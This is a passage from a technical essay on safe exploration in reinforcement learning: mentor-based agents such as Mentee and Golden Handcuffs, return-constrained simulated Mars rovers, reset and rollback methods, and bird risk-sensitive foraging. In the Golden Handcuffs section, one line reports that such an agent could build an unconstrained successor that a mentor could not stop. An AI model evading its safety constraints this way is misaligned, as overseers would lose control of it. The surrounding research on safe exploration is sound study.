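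min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}

where η is a constant that the designer sets. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq never commits itself to a whole expedition, and has to choose it afresh at each of the m steps. An agent locked into long expeditions would repeatedly see its value collapse.

Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no agent could meet the strong standard, but their proof covered only agents that never act at random. An agent that sometimes acts at random can explore less and less often without ever stopping. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores infinitely often, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In the same way, Inq can still try everything even though its exploration probability falls to zero as it runs out of things to learn.

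All three agents try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds. Simple random exploration isn't enough to meet either standard in general environments. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t could miss something visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

### When it is reasonable to stop

A Bayesian agent that only maximizes its expected reward may permanently stop exploring. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues think such an agent can reasonably decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk, and they illustrate this with a small example.

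The agent has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. At the start, the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, so the probability that this action gives a reward of 1 at step 0 is 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent never tests the uncertain action, its value is 0.5. If it tests the action once at step 0, it gets 1 for ever with a probability of 1/4. Otherwise it loses one reward and returns to the safe action:

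0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The early test is therefore worthwhile. Now suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Even if the agent assumes the best about the remaining 1/103, another test is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent should stick with the safe action. If the other action starts paying at step 5,000, the agent will never find out, and so it fails both standards. Its decision was still a sensible one given what it knew.

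How much a Bayesian agent explores depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with, and a bad prior can make it stop exploring far too early. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is convinced that departing from some arbitrary policy will bring it zero reward forever. Such an agent may never explore as long as the policy yields some reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration such as Thompson sampling to fix AIXI's failures, but that turns AIXI back into an agent that has to try everything.

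### How far the result reaches

The theorem applies only to agents guaranteed to do well in every computable environment. The proof relies on worlds in which the fourth jump off a cliff brings paradise. A sensible person gives such worlds almost no weight, but under either standard an agent has to do well in all of them, however unlikely. One can take this as a reason to give up the standard rather than to fear exploration. Cohen and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers in safe exploration need a different goal.

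An agent with a more modest goal can explore without testing everything. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish in a restaurant doesn't know whether she will like it, but she has good reason to think it won't poison her. An agent with a good enough model of its surroundings can choose unfamiliar actions in the same way, and some designs let it enter only states it can return from. Such an agent gives up the guarantee, because it never tests the actions that its model predicts are deadly.

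The theorem also sets no limit on how long destruction or incapacitation can take. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, and the agent tries it with probability 1/t at step t. The agent will almost surely destroy itself eventually. But in its first million steps, it tries the action only about 14 times on average and has an 87% chance of surviving. Its chance of having been destroyed doesn't reach 50% until around step 10³⁰.

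The theorem also doesn't show that every practical exploration bonus is fatal. It doesn't cover the curious Atari agents, because nobody has proved that they would do well in every computable environment. But an agent the theorem doesn't cover can be in more immediate danger than one it does. The agent with the two doors doesn't try everything infinitely often, yet without resets it soon fell into the pit.

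### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action that maximizes its expected reward under its current beliefs; otherwise, it lets the mentor choose. The mentor has to avoid whatever the designers fear, but doesn't have to be an expert.

The difficult part is deciding when to defer. Mentee is uncertain about two things, its environment and the mentor's policy, and it estimates how much it would learn about both from m steps of mentoring. Its probability of deferring is a weighted sum, over all lengths m, of

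min{1, (η/m) × expected information gain}

Mentee also counts mentoring periods that could have begun a few steps earlier, for the same reason that Inq considers expeditions already under way.

Cohen and colleagues proved two results for agents that do not become ever more farsighted. First, the probability that Mentee defers to its mentor falls to zero. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and it would exceed that limit if it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability. Second, Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Once Mentee can predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, it changes its behaviour if it is earning less.

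The experiment placed Mentee in a 10 by 10 grid containing walls, traps and dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor moved at random but knew where the traps were and avoided them. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

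The experiment shows that the idea can work on a small grid, with approximate planning, when the mentor already knows the one thing that matters. Mentee's exploration is safe, but it can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring. If it wrongly expects a high reward from an unfamiliar action, it will take that action without asking the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues compare this arrangement to childhood. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that she can recover from most mistakes, such as one that breaks her arm. By the time she is on her own, she should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

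### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) proposes an agent that also avoids unfamiliar actions when it is pursuing reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. Once the agent has learned from experience to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose, rather like a well-fed animal that avoids risks to protect what it has.

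At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a period of control, the mentor acts.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect from any policy. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor takes over for one step.
3. With a probability of t^(−1/3), a mentor chosen at random takes over for a longer period, which lasts (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

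The second rule is the safety trigger. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L for ever and can receive at most 1 otherwise. Its expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L set to 999, a one in 500 chance of disaster is enough to make the agent hand over control.

The Golden Handcuffs agent avoids new things because its prior includes worlds that match everything it has seen until a certain event first happens, and then give a reward of −L forever. No amount of past experience can rule these worlds out. The Try Everything proof uses the opposite kind of world, where one more attempt leads to permanently high reward, a possibility that an asymptotically optimal agent can't ignore.

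Ebtekar and Cohen's safety guarantee depends on how simple the feared event is. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell when the event E has happened. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does. If L is a thousand times larger than this, the mentors have to cause the event 36 times before the agent may do so on its own. The guarantee covers every sufficiently simple event, so the designer doesn't have to list the dangers in advance.

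The performance guarantee is that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but about T^(2/3) of its first T steps. Ignoring constants, that would be 10,000 exceptions in a million steps, but the constants are large. The main terms of the bound grow with the square of L, and each extra bit in the description of a feared event doubles the L that the designer needs, which roughly quadruples those terms. Like the two standards of asymptotic optimality, the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so it wouldn't penalize a fall into a trap, which only the safety guarantee protects against.

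Mentors also have to spend a lot of time controlling the agent. The share of steps they control eventually falls to zero, but under the proof's schedule with a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor is still in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 26% around step one billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly, because the agent has to consider every possible program. They report no experiments with an approximation. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't achieve first. All its mentors have to be safe, even in situations they inherit from the agent. The agent could also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop it.

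### Asking for help, and doing without it

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an agent either keeps asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor can always avoid one. The agent can learn to manage alone if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn and if what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

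In their 2025 paper on the Heaven or Hell problem, Plaut and colleagues turned this into a guarantee about reward. Their agent compares its current state with earlier ones in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor. The guarantee compares the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state but acts separately, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven scores very badly.

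The agent has to ask many questions. Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps if states had one dimension, and more than 500,000 if they had ten. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

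These proofs allow for a mentor who performs poorly, but the mentor's mistakes limit how safe the agent can be. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared practical methods that consult an existing controller (the expert) during training, and deliberately made the controller worse in several ways. No method was best everywhere, and each failed predictably on some kind of task. When the expert was already about as good as an agent could become by itself, one method did worse than learning without an expert. The study was about performance, not avoiding irreversible harm, but a designer who relies on a mentor has to expect similar problems.

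Liaw and Plaut (2025) removed the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either follows a policy it already has or abstains for a reward of zero. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with the situation's distance from familiar ones. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always follows the policy on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can learn safely, and the best it can do is abstain every time.

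Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's agent acts only in a trusted region around what it knows, and stops acting wherever its experience shows that the policy does harm. Its average regret shrinks to zero when the situations come independently from one fixed distribution. But the approach assumes that abstaining is always safe, and it isn't safe for a surgical robot halfway through an operation or a bird that needs to eat.

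## A simulated Mars rover that may explore only where it can return

An agent without a mentor can still avoid traps by never going anywhere it might not get back from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this rule into a constraint that designers can add to most exploration bonuses. The agent still earns its bonus for novelty but may follow only plans that leave it a good enough chance of getting home. Their main test used a simulated rover on a map of real Martian terrain.

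### A good enough chance of getting home

Demanding a certain return would rule out almost everything, because some unlucky run of events can nearly always break a machine. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a safety level δ, such as 0.98. The agent explores with one policy, πₒ, until a random recall time T, and then switches to a return policy, πᵣ. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is some πᵣ for which

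E_β E_{s₀,πₒ} [ E_{S_T,πᵣ} [B] ] ≥ δ

Here s₀ is home and S_T is the agent's state when the recall comes. B is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't, so the innermost average is its chance of getting home from S_T. The next average is over the states it might have reached by exploring, and E_β averages over the ways it thinks its world might work. Among the policies that meet the constraint, the agent picks the one with the highest expected total of task reward and bonus.

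The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step. Moldovan and Abbeel used a γ of 0.999 for Mars, so it comes after 1,000 steps on average. This makes the constraint weak against distant dangers. A plan certain to strand the rover at step 5,000 would still pass at a δ of 0.98, because the recall would come earlier 99.3% of the time. But the rover replans after every move, so it has many chances to turn back before then.

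### Simpler rules that fail

The danger of a place can depend on how long the agent stays there. A list of forbidden states would be easier to use, but it can't account for this. Suppose each step on a patch of loose sand has a 5% chance of trapping a rover for good. The rover has a 95% chance of getting away if it crosses in one step, but only an 8% chance if it stays for 50 steps. Both plans use the same patch, so the list must either allow both or forbid both.

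The constraint requires a single return policy that works across all the possibilities the agent is considering, because knowing that some way back exists also isn't enough. For example, a rover might be in a basin with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and be unable to tell which is which. A route home certainly exists, but the rover would have to guess, and it would guess wrong half the time.

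Planning with average dynamics is also misleading. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be firm, so that the rover can always climb it, or loose, so that it never can. A planner that used the average would give each attempt a 50% chance of success and expect ten attempts to all fail only about once in 1,000 cases. But if the first attempt fails, so will all the others, so the rover's actual chance of being stranded is 50%.

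### Solving for the way back first

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel proved this by building worlds in which each passage opens only if some unknown statement is true. Deciding whether the agent could ever get home in such a world means solving 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle.

The method replaces the exact constraint with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. The agent plans with average dynamics but incurs a penalty for every transition it is unsure about. If a slope is climbable with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when the agent is certain and largest when p is 0.5.

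Suppose the only way out of a hollow is a slope that the rover has an 80% chance of being able to climb. Without a penalty, the average model gives a return probability of 1, because the rover can keep trying. With the penalty of 0.32 for each attempt, the estimated chance v of getting out satisfies

v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v − 0.32

so v is 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the rover overestimates its risk of failure by a factor of two, as Moldovan and Abbeel also found in their tests. It may refuse some drops that it could safely make, but it won't accept one because of an average that hides the danger.

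The planning then takes two steps:

1. Find the return policy with the best penalized chance of getting home, and record that chance for every state.
2. Find the exploration policy that collects the most reward and bonus while the average of those chances, minus penalties for uncertain transitions on the way out, stays at δ or above.

After each move, the rover updates its beliefs with what it has seen and repeats both steps. The policies from the second step often choose between several actions at random, which sometimes made the rover wander. Moldovan and Abbeel had it take the safest of the proposed actions instead.

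### On Martian terrain

Moldovan and Abbeel modelled their simulated rover on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, which could drive about 20 metres before new instructions reached it from Earth. They divided the 2 km by 1 km test area into 5,000 squares, each 20 metres across. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so many of its moves were one-way. It started with height data from an orbiting camera, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and could measure nearby heights much more precisely. It earned a larger bonus for viewing ground whose height was still uncertain.

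Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The score was the fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the rover was about the heights in the whole area.

| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, where it had little left to see. Even under the strictest of these constraints, the rover learned more than twice as much. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to plain average dynamics did as badly as one with no limit. At a δ of 1, safe exploration was impossible. Moldovan and Abbeel also found that constrained agents uncovered a larger share of the map than unconstrained ones in small random grids with cliffs.

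Caution can therefore help an agent explore more when some moves are one-way. But the Martian figures come from a single area, with one result for each setting. The 0.98 safety level also applies to each plan, not the whole mission, because the algorithm treats the rover's current position as home whenever it replans. If a rover took a separate 2% risk 50 times, it would have only a 36% chance of avoiding trouble. The rover that learned most had a δ of only 0.70, which few people would accept for a real spacecraft.

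### Getting home is not the same as doing no harm

The constraint requires only that the agent can return to its home state. If that state consists only of the rover's position, a rover that crushes another team's instrument and then drives home still counts as safe under the constraint. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) likewise treat safe exploration and avoiding side effects as related but different problems.

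Designers could include the instrument's condition in the description of home. Breaking the instrument would then make home unreachable, so the constraint would count against any plan that risked breaking it. But the designers would have to list everything worth protecting and leave out anything the rover can't help changing, such as the smoothness of the sand. Moldovan and Abbeel's method also accepts other constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a set of approved states and actions, but someone has to decide which ones to approve.

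Some harm doesn't show up in the final state. A robot that knocks a person over can go back to its dock, and the person can get up and recover completely, but the fall still hurt. A reversibility test would fail to detect this however well the designers described the state.

### Judging a slope before driving on it

A rover has to decide whether a slope is safe before it drives there. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) had a simulated rover infer this from nearby ground. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from measured ones and gives a margin of error for each prediction. The margin grows with distance from the measurements.

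Suppose every place has a safety score that has to be at least 2, and that the score can't change by more than 1 per metre. If the rover is confident that the score where it stands is at least 5, everything within 3 metres must be safe. The rover may enter a new place only if three conditions hold:

- The place is safe with high confidence.
- The rover can reach it from ground it has already approved.
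- It can get back to that ground by a route that is also safe.

Among the places it can safely reach and return from, the rover considers those where a favorable measurement could prove further ground safe, and visits the one it is most uncertain about. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this method never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

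The simulation used the same Martian coordinates as Moldovan and Abbeel, with an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb 30 degrees but treated anything above 25 as unsafe. In 525 rounds of measurement, it explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater in one corner. A rover that checked slopes but not return routes soon got stuck. One that ignored the slope limit crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move, and one that moved at random also attempted one. A fourth, which always measured the most uncertain safe place whether or not that could open up new ground, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

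The theorem requires wide margins of error, which would have made the rover very cautious. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins in the experiment and tuned the model to get both safety and good coverage, so the simulated rover's success isn't a direct test of the theorem's guarantee.

The method also requires the rover to know from the start at least one safe place and how abruptly safety can change. A hidden shaft with vertical sides would break the smoothness assumption, and measurements taken beside it might give no warning. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explain that such assumptions are hard to avoid because without a known safe starting point, the agent has no acceptable first action, and without some regularity, it can't infer anything about places it hasn't visited.

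Wachi and Sui also point out that the safest policy is often to stay put, which makes a rover useless. Their agent first expands the region it can certify as safe, then looks for the most reward inside it.

### Learning how to get back

These rovers plan on a grid with known rules of movement. A robot arm handling loose objects usually has no such model, so it has to learn what it can undo. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then tries to restore the starting state so the agent can practise again without human help.

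The reset policy also acts as a safety check. For each action the forward policy proposes, the agent estimates how much reward the reset policy could earn afterwards. If the reset policy earns a reward of 1 for restoring the starting state and 0 otherwise, this estimate is roughly the probability that the reset will succeed. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent cancels the action and begins the reset. The permitted area grows as the reset policy improves, rather like the area a mouse explores from its home base. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the agent triggers a hard reset, in which a person would have to restore the starting state.

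In a small grid with inescapable squares, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulated task where an arm pushed a puck, the method earned as much reward as ordinary training with half the hard resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as usual and ended up with a higher reward, because it no longer spent much of its training at the bottom of the cliff.

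All these experiments took place in simulation, and the method did not eliminate early mistakes. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. It therefore needs someone to rescue it while it learns, and a rover on Mars has no one to do that. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

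Rahaman and colleagues tried to measure irreversibility without training a reset policy. They trained a function h on the experience of an agent that acts at random, so that h tends to rise as time passes. Random actions break vases but hardly ever mend them, so states with more broken vases get a higher h. The agent's reward, which can include an exploration bonus, then becomes

new reward = old reward − β × max{h(next state) − h(current state), 0}

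A reversible move carries no penalty on average, and the penalty for breaking 100 vases is about 100 times the penalty for breaking one. The measure depends on whose behaviour the function learns from. If it learned from someone who repairs pottery, it would associate broken vases with the past and whole ones with the future. Learning from random behaviour avoids this problem, but a random agent may never reach the most dangerous parts of a complicated world.

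A penalty of this kind also discourages useful changes. Rahaman and colleagues mention the disappearing bricks in Breakout as an example of irreversibility, yet the player scores by destroying them. Cooking, surgery and drilling a rock sample all involve irreversible steps. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent can reset from at least one of the best outcomes. In one of their grids, two goals were equally good but one was a trap, and the reset policy steered the agent to the other. If the trap had been the only goal, the reset policy would have kept the agent from finishing its task.

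### Asking for help once stuck

PAINT, Xie and colleagues' method, similarly assumes that the best policy never has to enter an irreversible state. Its agent learns to recognize when it is stuck and then calls a person, unlike an agent that hands over to a mentor before trying something unfamiliar. A classifier estimates the probability that the current state is reversible, and the agent asks for a reset when this falls below 0.5. The person resets the scene and labels the states since their last visit. In training, every irreversible state counts as worse than the lowest reward the task can give.

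The agent can also act at random for a while before help arrives. This risks little because it is already stuck, and in a maze with trenches, the extra experience of being stuck helped it learn faster. In simulated robot arm tasks, PAINT needed 80 resets for moving a mug and 124 for inserting a peg, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. In the maze, a person would have had to label about 3,260 of 200,000 states.

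In the maze, the classifier correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible but marked everything else as irreversible, even places the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues regard this error as an advantage because the agent had no need to visit those places, but it would be a serious fault in an agent that is supposed to explore.

### Rollback and recovery

Rollback means undoing a bad step after it has happened. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, tested it on a standard grid in which an agent walks beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. When a move turned out much worse than expected, the software put the agent back where it had been. Over 100,000 episodes, falls dropped from an average of 2.2 per episode to 0.004.

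The average score of −180 makes the agent look better than it was. The score matches a penalty of 1 point for every step that the software didn't undo, so the agent evidently lost no points for the falls that were undone. A version with rollback alone used it 2.4 times per episode, close to the ordinary agent's 2.2 falls, so it probably stepped off the cliff about as often and the simulator reversed the falls. Sorstkins and colleagues also gave their agent a learned estimate of reversibility, similar in purpose to the function h. Used without rollback, this estimate made the agent fall slightly more often than ordinary learning did.

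Rollback is a reset that goes back one step instead of to the beginning. It only works where something can restore the previous state, as Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge, and a rover in a crater can be neither rolled back nor fully reset.

A physical robot can sometimes recover before it is damaged. *SafeExplorer* (2026) adds a recovery controller that takes over when a walking robot is about to fall. This reduced falls during training, but the experiments used only simulated robots, and the method relies on a safe region that its designers drew by hand.

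Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, used a real robot arm, which learned to plug a USB connector into a slot without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a motherboard. Before each movement, a neural network estimates both the risk of a violation and its own uncertainty about that risk. If either is too high, a recovery policy moves the arm somewhere safer. During three-hour training sessions, the arm averaged 15 unsafe events, compared with 56 for a standard method without recovery and 35 for a method that used the same recovery policy based on estimated risk alone. By the end, it inserted the plug successfully 83% of the time, compared with 71% and 68% for the other two methods, respectively.

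Most of the improvement came from treating uncertainty as a reason to stop, since SEVI averaged 32 unsafe events when it used risk alone. Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee, and the arm was learning a set task without a bonus for novelty. The network flagged 82% of the unsafe runs in the usual setting but only 57% after the researchers added other objects and rearranged the cables. Much of the robot's information about danger came from people, who had guided the arm back from near-failure 200 times before it began to learn on its own.

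## Birds that gamble when food is short and give up food for information

A small bird in winter can't afford to wait when it is unsure, as a rover can when it stops at a slope and waits for instructions. The bird burns much of its reserves every night and has to replace them before the next. If the food it can count on isn't enough, it will starve if it sticks to that food. Biologists have studied what birds do in this position by letting them choose between a steady feeder and a variable one.

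### Juncos with two feeders

In 1980, Caraco, Martindale and Whittam reported that yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds, avoided a variable feeder when they could expect enough food for the day and preferred it when they couldn't. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) describes the clearest demonstration, which Caraco and colleagues published in 1990. The birds chose between an option that always gave three seeds and one that gave either none or six, with equal probability. At 19°C, an average of three seeds per trial was enough to maintain their weight, and they preferred the steady option. At 1°C, three seeds weren't enough because the birds needed more energy, and they preferred the variable option, although it gave no more food on average.

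*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reports a similar test on four birds of a related species. A junco in Caraco's aviary needed 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight, and after the first 90 minutes of feeding it still needed 602. Caraco then withheld food for one to four hours and fed the bird at a fixed average rate, so he could calculate how many seeds it would get before the lights went out.

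Each experiment had 24 learning trials, 12 at each feeder, followed by 25 free choices. Caraco counted a preference when the bird chose the same feeder at least 18 times.

| Energy budget | Seeds expected (602 needed) | Preferred steady feeder | Preferred variable feeder | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 | 26 experiments | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 585 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 270 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

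Given a choice between a feeder that always gave three seeds and one that gave either none or six, one junco chose the steady feeder 22 times out of 25 on a positive energy budget and 3 times out of 25 on a negative one. But all 84 experiments used the same four birds. Birds on a negative budget had also gone longest without food, so they may have been responding to hunger rather than to a forecast of their reserves at dusk.

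### The energy budget rule

In 1981, Stephens explained the switch by considering a bird's chance of surviving the night. Suppose a bird needs 20 units of food by dusk. A steady option will give it 18, and a variable one will give it 12 or 24 with equal probability. Both average 18, but the bird will die if it takes the steady option and has a 50% chance of surviving if it gambles. If the night is milder and the bird needs only 15 units, the steady option guarantees survival and gambling lowers the chance to 50%.

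According to the energy budget rule, an animal should prefer the variable option when it expects to fall short of what it needs, and the steady option when it expects to have enough. Biologists call the first preference risk-prone and the second risk-averse. By "risk" they mean variation in the amount of food, not danger.

In the general version, the bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird needs R to survive:

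chance of survival = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the bird needs 20 and expects 18, raising σ from 2 to 6 raises its chance of survival from 16% to 37%. If it needs only 15, the same increase lowers its chance from 93% to 69%.

Real birds also face other thresholds. Suppose a bird needs 15 units of food to survive and 20 to breed. With a steady 18, it survives but never breeds. With an even chance of 12 or 24, it breeds half the time and dies the other half. An even chance of 16 or 20 is better than either, because the bird always survives and has a 50% chance of breeding. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) reports that Hurly used a model of this kind to explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred an option with intermediate variation.

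A bird can also starve before dusk. If its reserves are already dangerously low in the morning, one empty feeder could kill it, so the steady option may be better even on a negative energy budget. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, cite this as one reason hungry animals sometimes avoid the variable option.

### A patchy record

Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed the evidence in 2013. According to Houston and Rosenström, only 10 of the 35 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets found the predicted switch.

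Lim and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that many of the failures came from situations where the choice made little difference to survival. If a bird needs 20 units and expects 19 from either option, a gamble with a standard deviation of 6 raises its chance of survival from zero to 43%. If it expects only 8, the gamble raises that chance to just 2%. Above the threshold, gambling lowers the chance of survival by 43 percentage points for a bird that expects 21 units, but by only 2 points for one that expects 32. Natural selection should therefore favour the rule strongly only near the threshold. Lim and colleagues add that negative results have tended to come from larger species, which are less likely to starve in a single night.

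The dark-eyed juncos don't fit this defence well. Their variable feeder never gave more than twice its average, so on the negative budget even a bird that won every gamble would have collected only 540 of the 602 seeds it needed. On the positive budget, it had almost 300 to spare. Yet the birds' preferences were most consistent in these two conditions. A junco can live off its fat for a while, so it may survive on fewer than 602 seeds. Still, the birds may have been following a cruder rule, such as gambling when hungry. The defence also makes the energy-budget rule harder to refute, because an animal far from the threshold can do almost anything without contradicting it.

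Houston and Rosenström think the evidence for the rule is more open to criticism than the theory. A bird that follows the rule should never leave the variable feeder because of a bad result, since a loss makes the bird need the gamble even more. But monkeys and people often switch after a loss.

A rival explanation is that animals perceive amounts on a roughly logarithmic scale, so five seeds seem further from one than from nine. In *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues (2021) trained black garden ants to recognize the smells of two sugar solutions, one of constant strength and one that alternated between weak and strong. When the average strengths were equal, 58 of 64 ants chose the constant solution. When the two options were matched on a logarithmic scale instead, the ants had no clear preference. Logarithmic perception could explain why animals so often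 avoid variable amounts, but not why a cold junco seeks them out. Lim and colleagues count only 8 of the same 35 studies in favour of a theory of this type, which predicts risk aversion at every energy budget.

Experiments on starlings have given the rule especially little support. Bateson mentions two that changed the birds' food intake without affecting their preferences. In *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, Andrews, Nettle and colleagues (2018) used weight change as a rough measure of energy budget. Birds that gained more weight chose the variable option more often, which is the opposite of the prediction.

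Two studies from 2025 give mixed evidence. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) let 46 lizards choose between a dish that always held two mealworms and one that held either none or four. Lizards that ate every day chose the steady dish 9.9 times on average and the variable one 7.3 times. Lizards that had gone 48 hours without food chose the steady dish 7.5 times and the variable one 10 times. The preference shifted as predicted, but each group chose its preferred dish only about 57% of the time. Banerjee and Thaker didn't measure energy budgets, and weight changes did not differ significantly between the groups, so the starved lizards may not have faced a real shortfall.

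Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, had four rats move between two areas where food became scarcer the longer they stayed. In some sessions an area gave twice as many pellets half as often, which made its supply more variable. When changing areas took 5 seconds, the rats spent less time in the more variable areas. When it took 30 seconds, they earned less food and stayed equally long in both kinds of area. Garcia and Wikenheiser say this contradicts the energy budget rule, but the rule predicts more tolerance of variation when food is scarce, which matches the direction of the change. The experiment is a weak test of the rule because the rats received extra food to keep their weight stable.

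### Known odds and unknown ones

A junco that prefers the variable feeder has already visited both feeders 12 times and had a chance to learn what they offer, so it isn't seeking novelty. De Agrò and colleagues distinguish risk, where an animal knows the odds but not the result, from uncertainty, where it doesn't know the odds either. Rolling a die is risky if you know how many sides it has and uncertain if you don't. The juncos faced risk rather than the uncertainty that an exploring agent faces.

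Most exploration bonuses would not have reproduced the juncos' choices. After the learning trials, a count-based bonus would have been 1/√12, or about 0.29, for both feeders. A bonus for information gain would have been small for both once the agent knew the odds. A bonus for prediction error would have favoured the variable feeder, for the same reason that it draws agents to a noisy television, but it would have done so just as much on a warm day as on a cold one.

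In almost every experiment, the juncos sometimes chose the feeder they liked less. Caraco suspected that they were exploring to check whether it had changed, as food sources in nature often do, but he couldn't rule out that they were mixing the two feeders to get the amount of variation they preferred.

Garcia and Wikenheiser tested for information-seeking more directly. Rats and other foragers tend to stay in a patch of food longer than they should to get the most food, and some researchers think they do so to learn how good the patch is. If so, they should stay longer in variable patches, which take longer to learn about. The rats overstayed, but no longer in variable patches than in steady ones, and they overstayed more as they became familiar with the patches.

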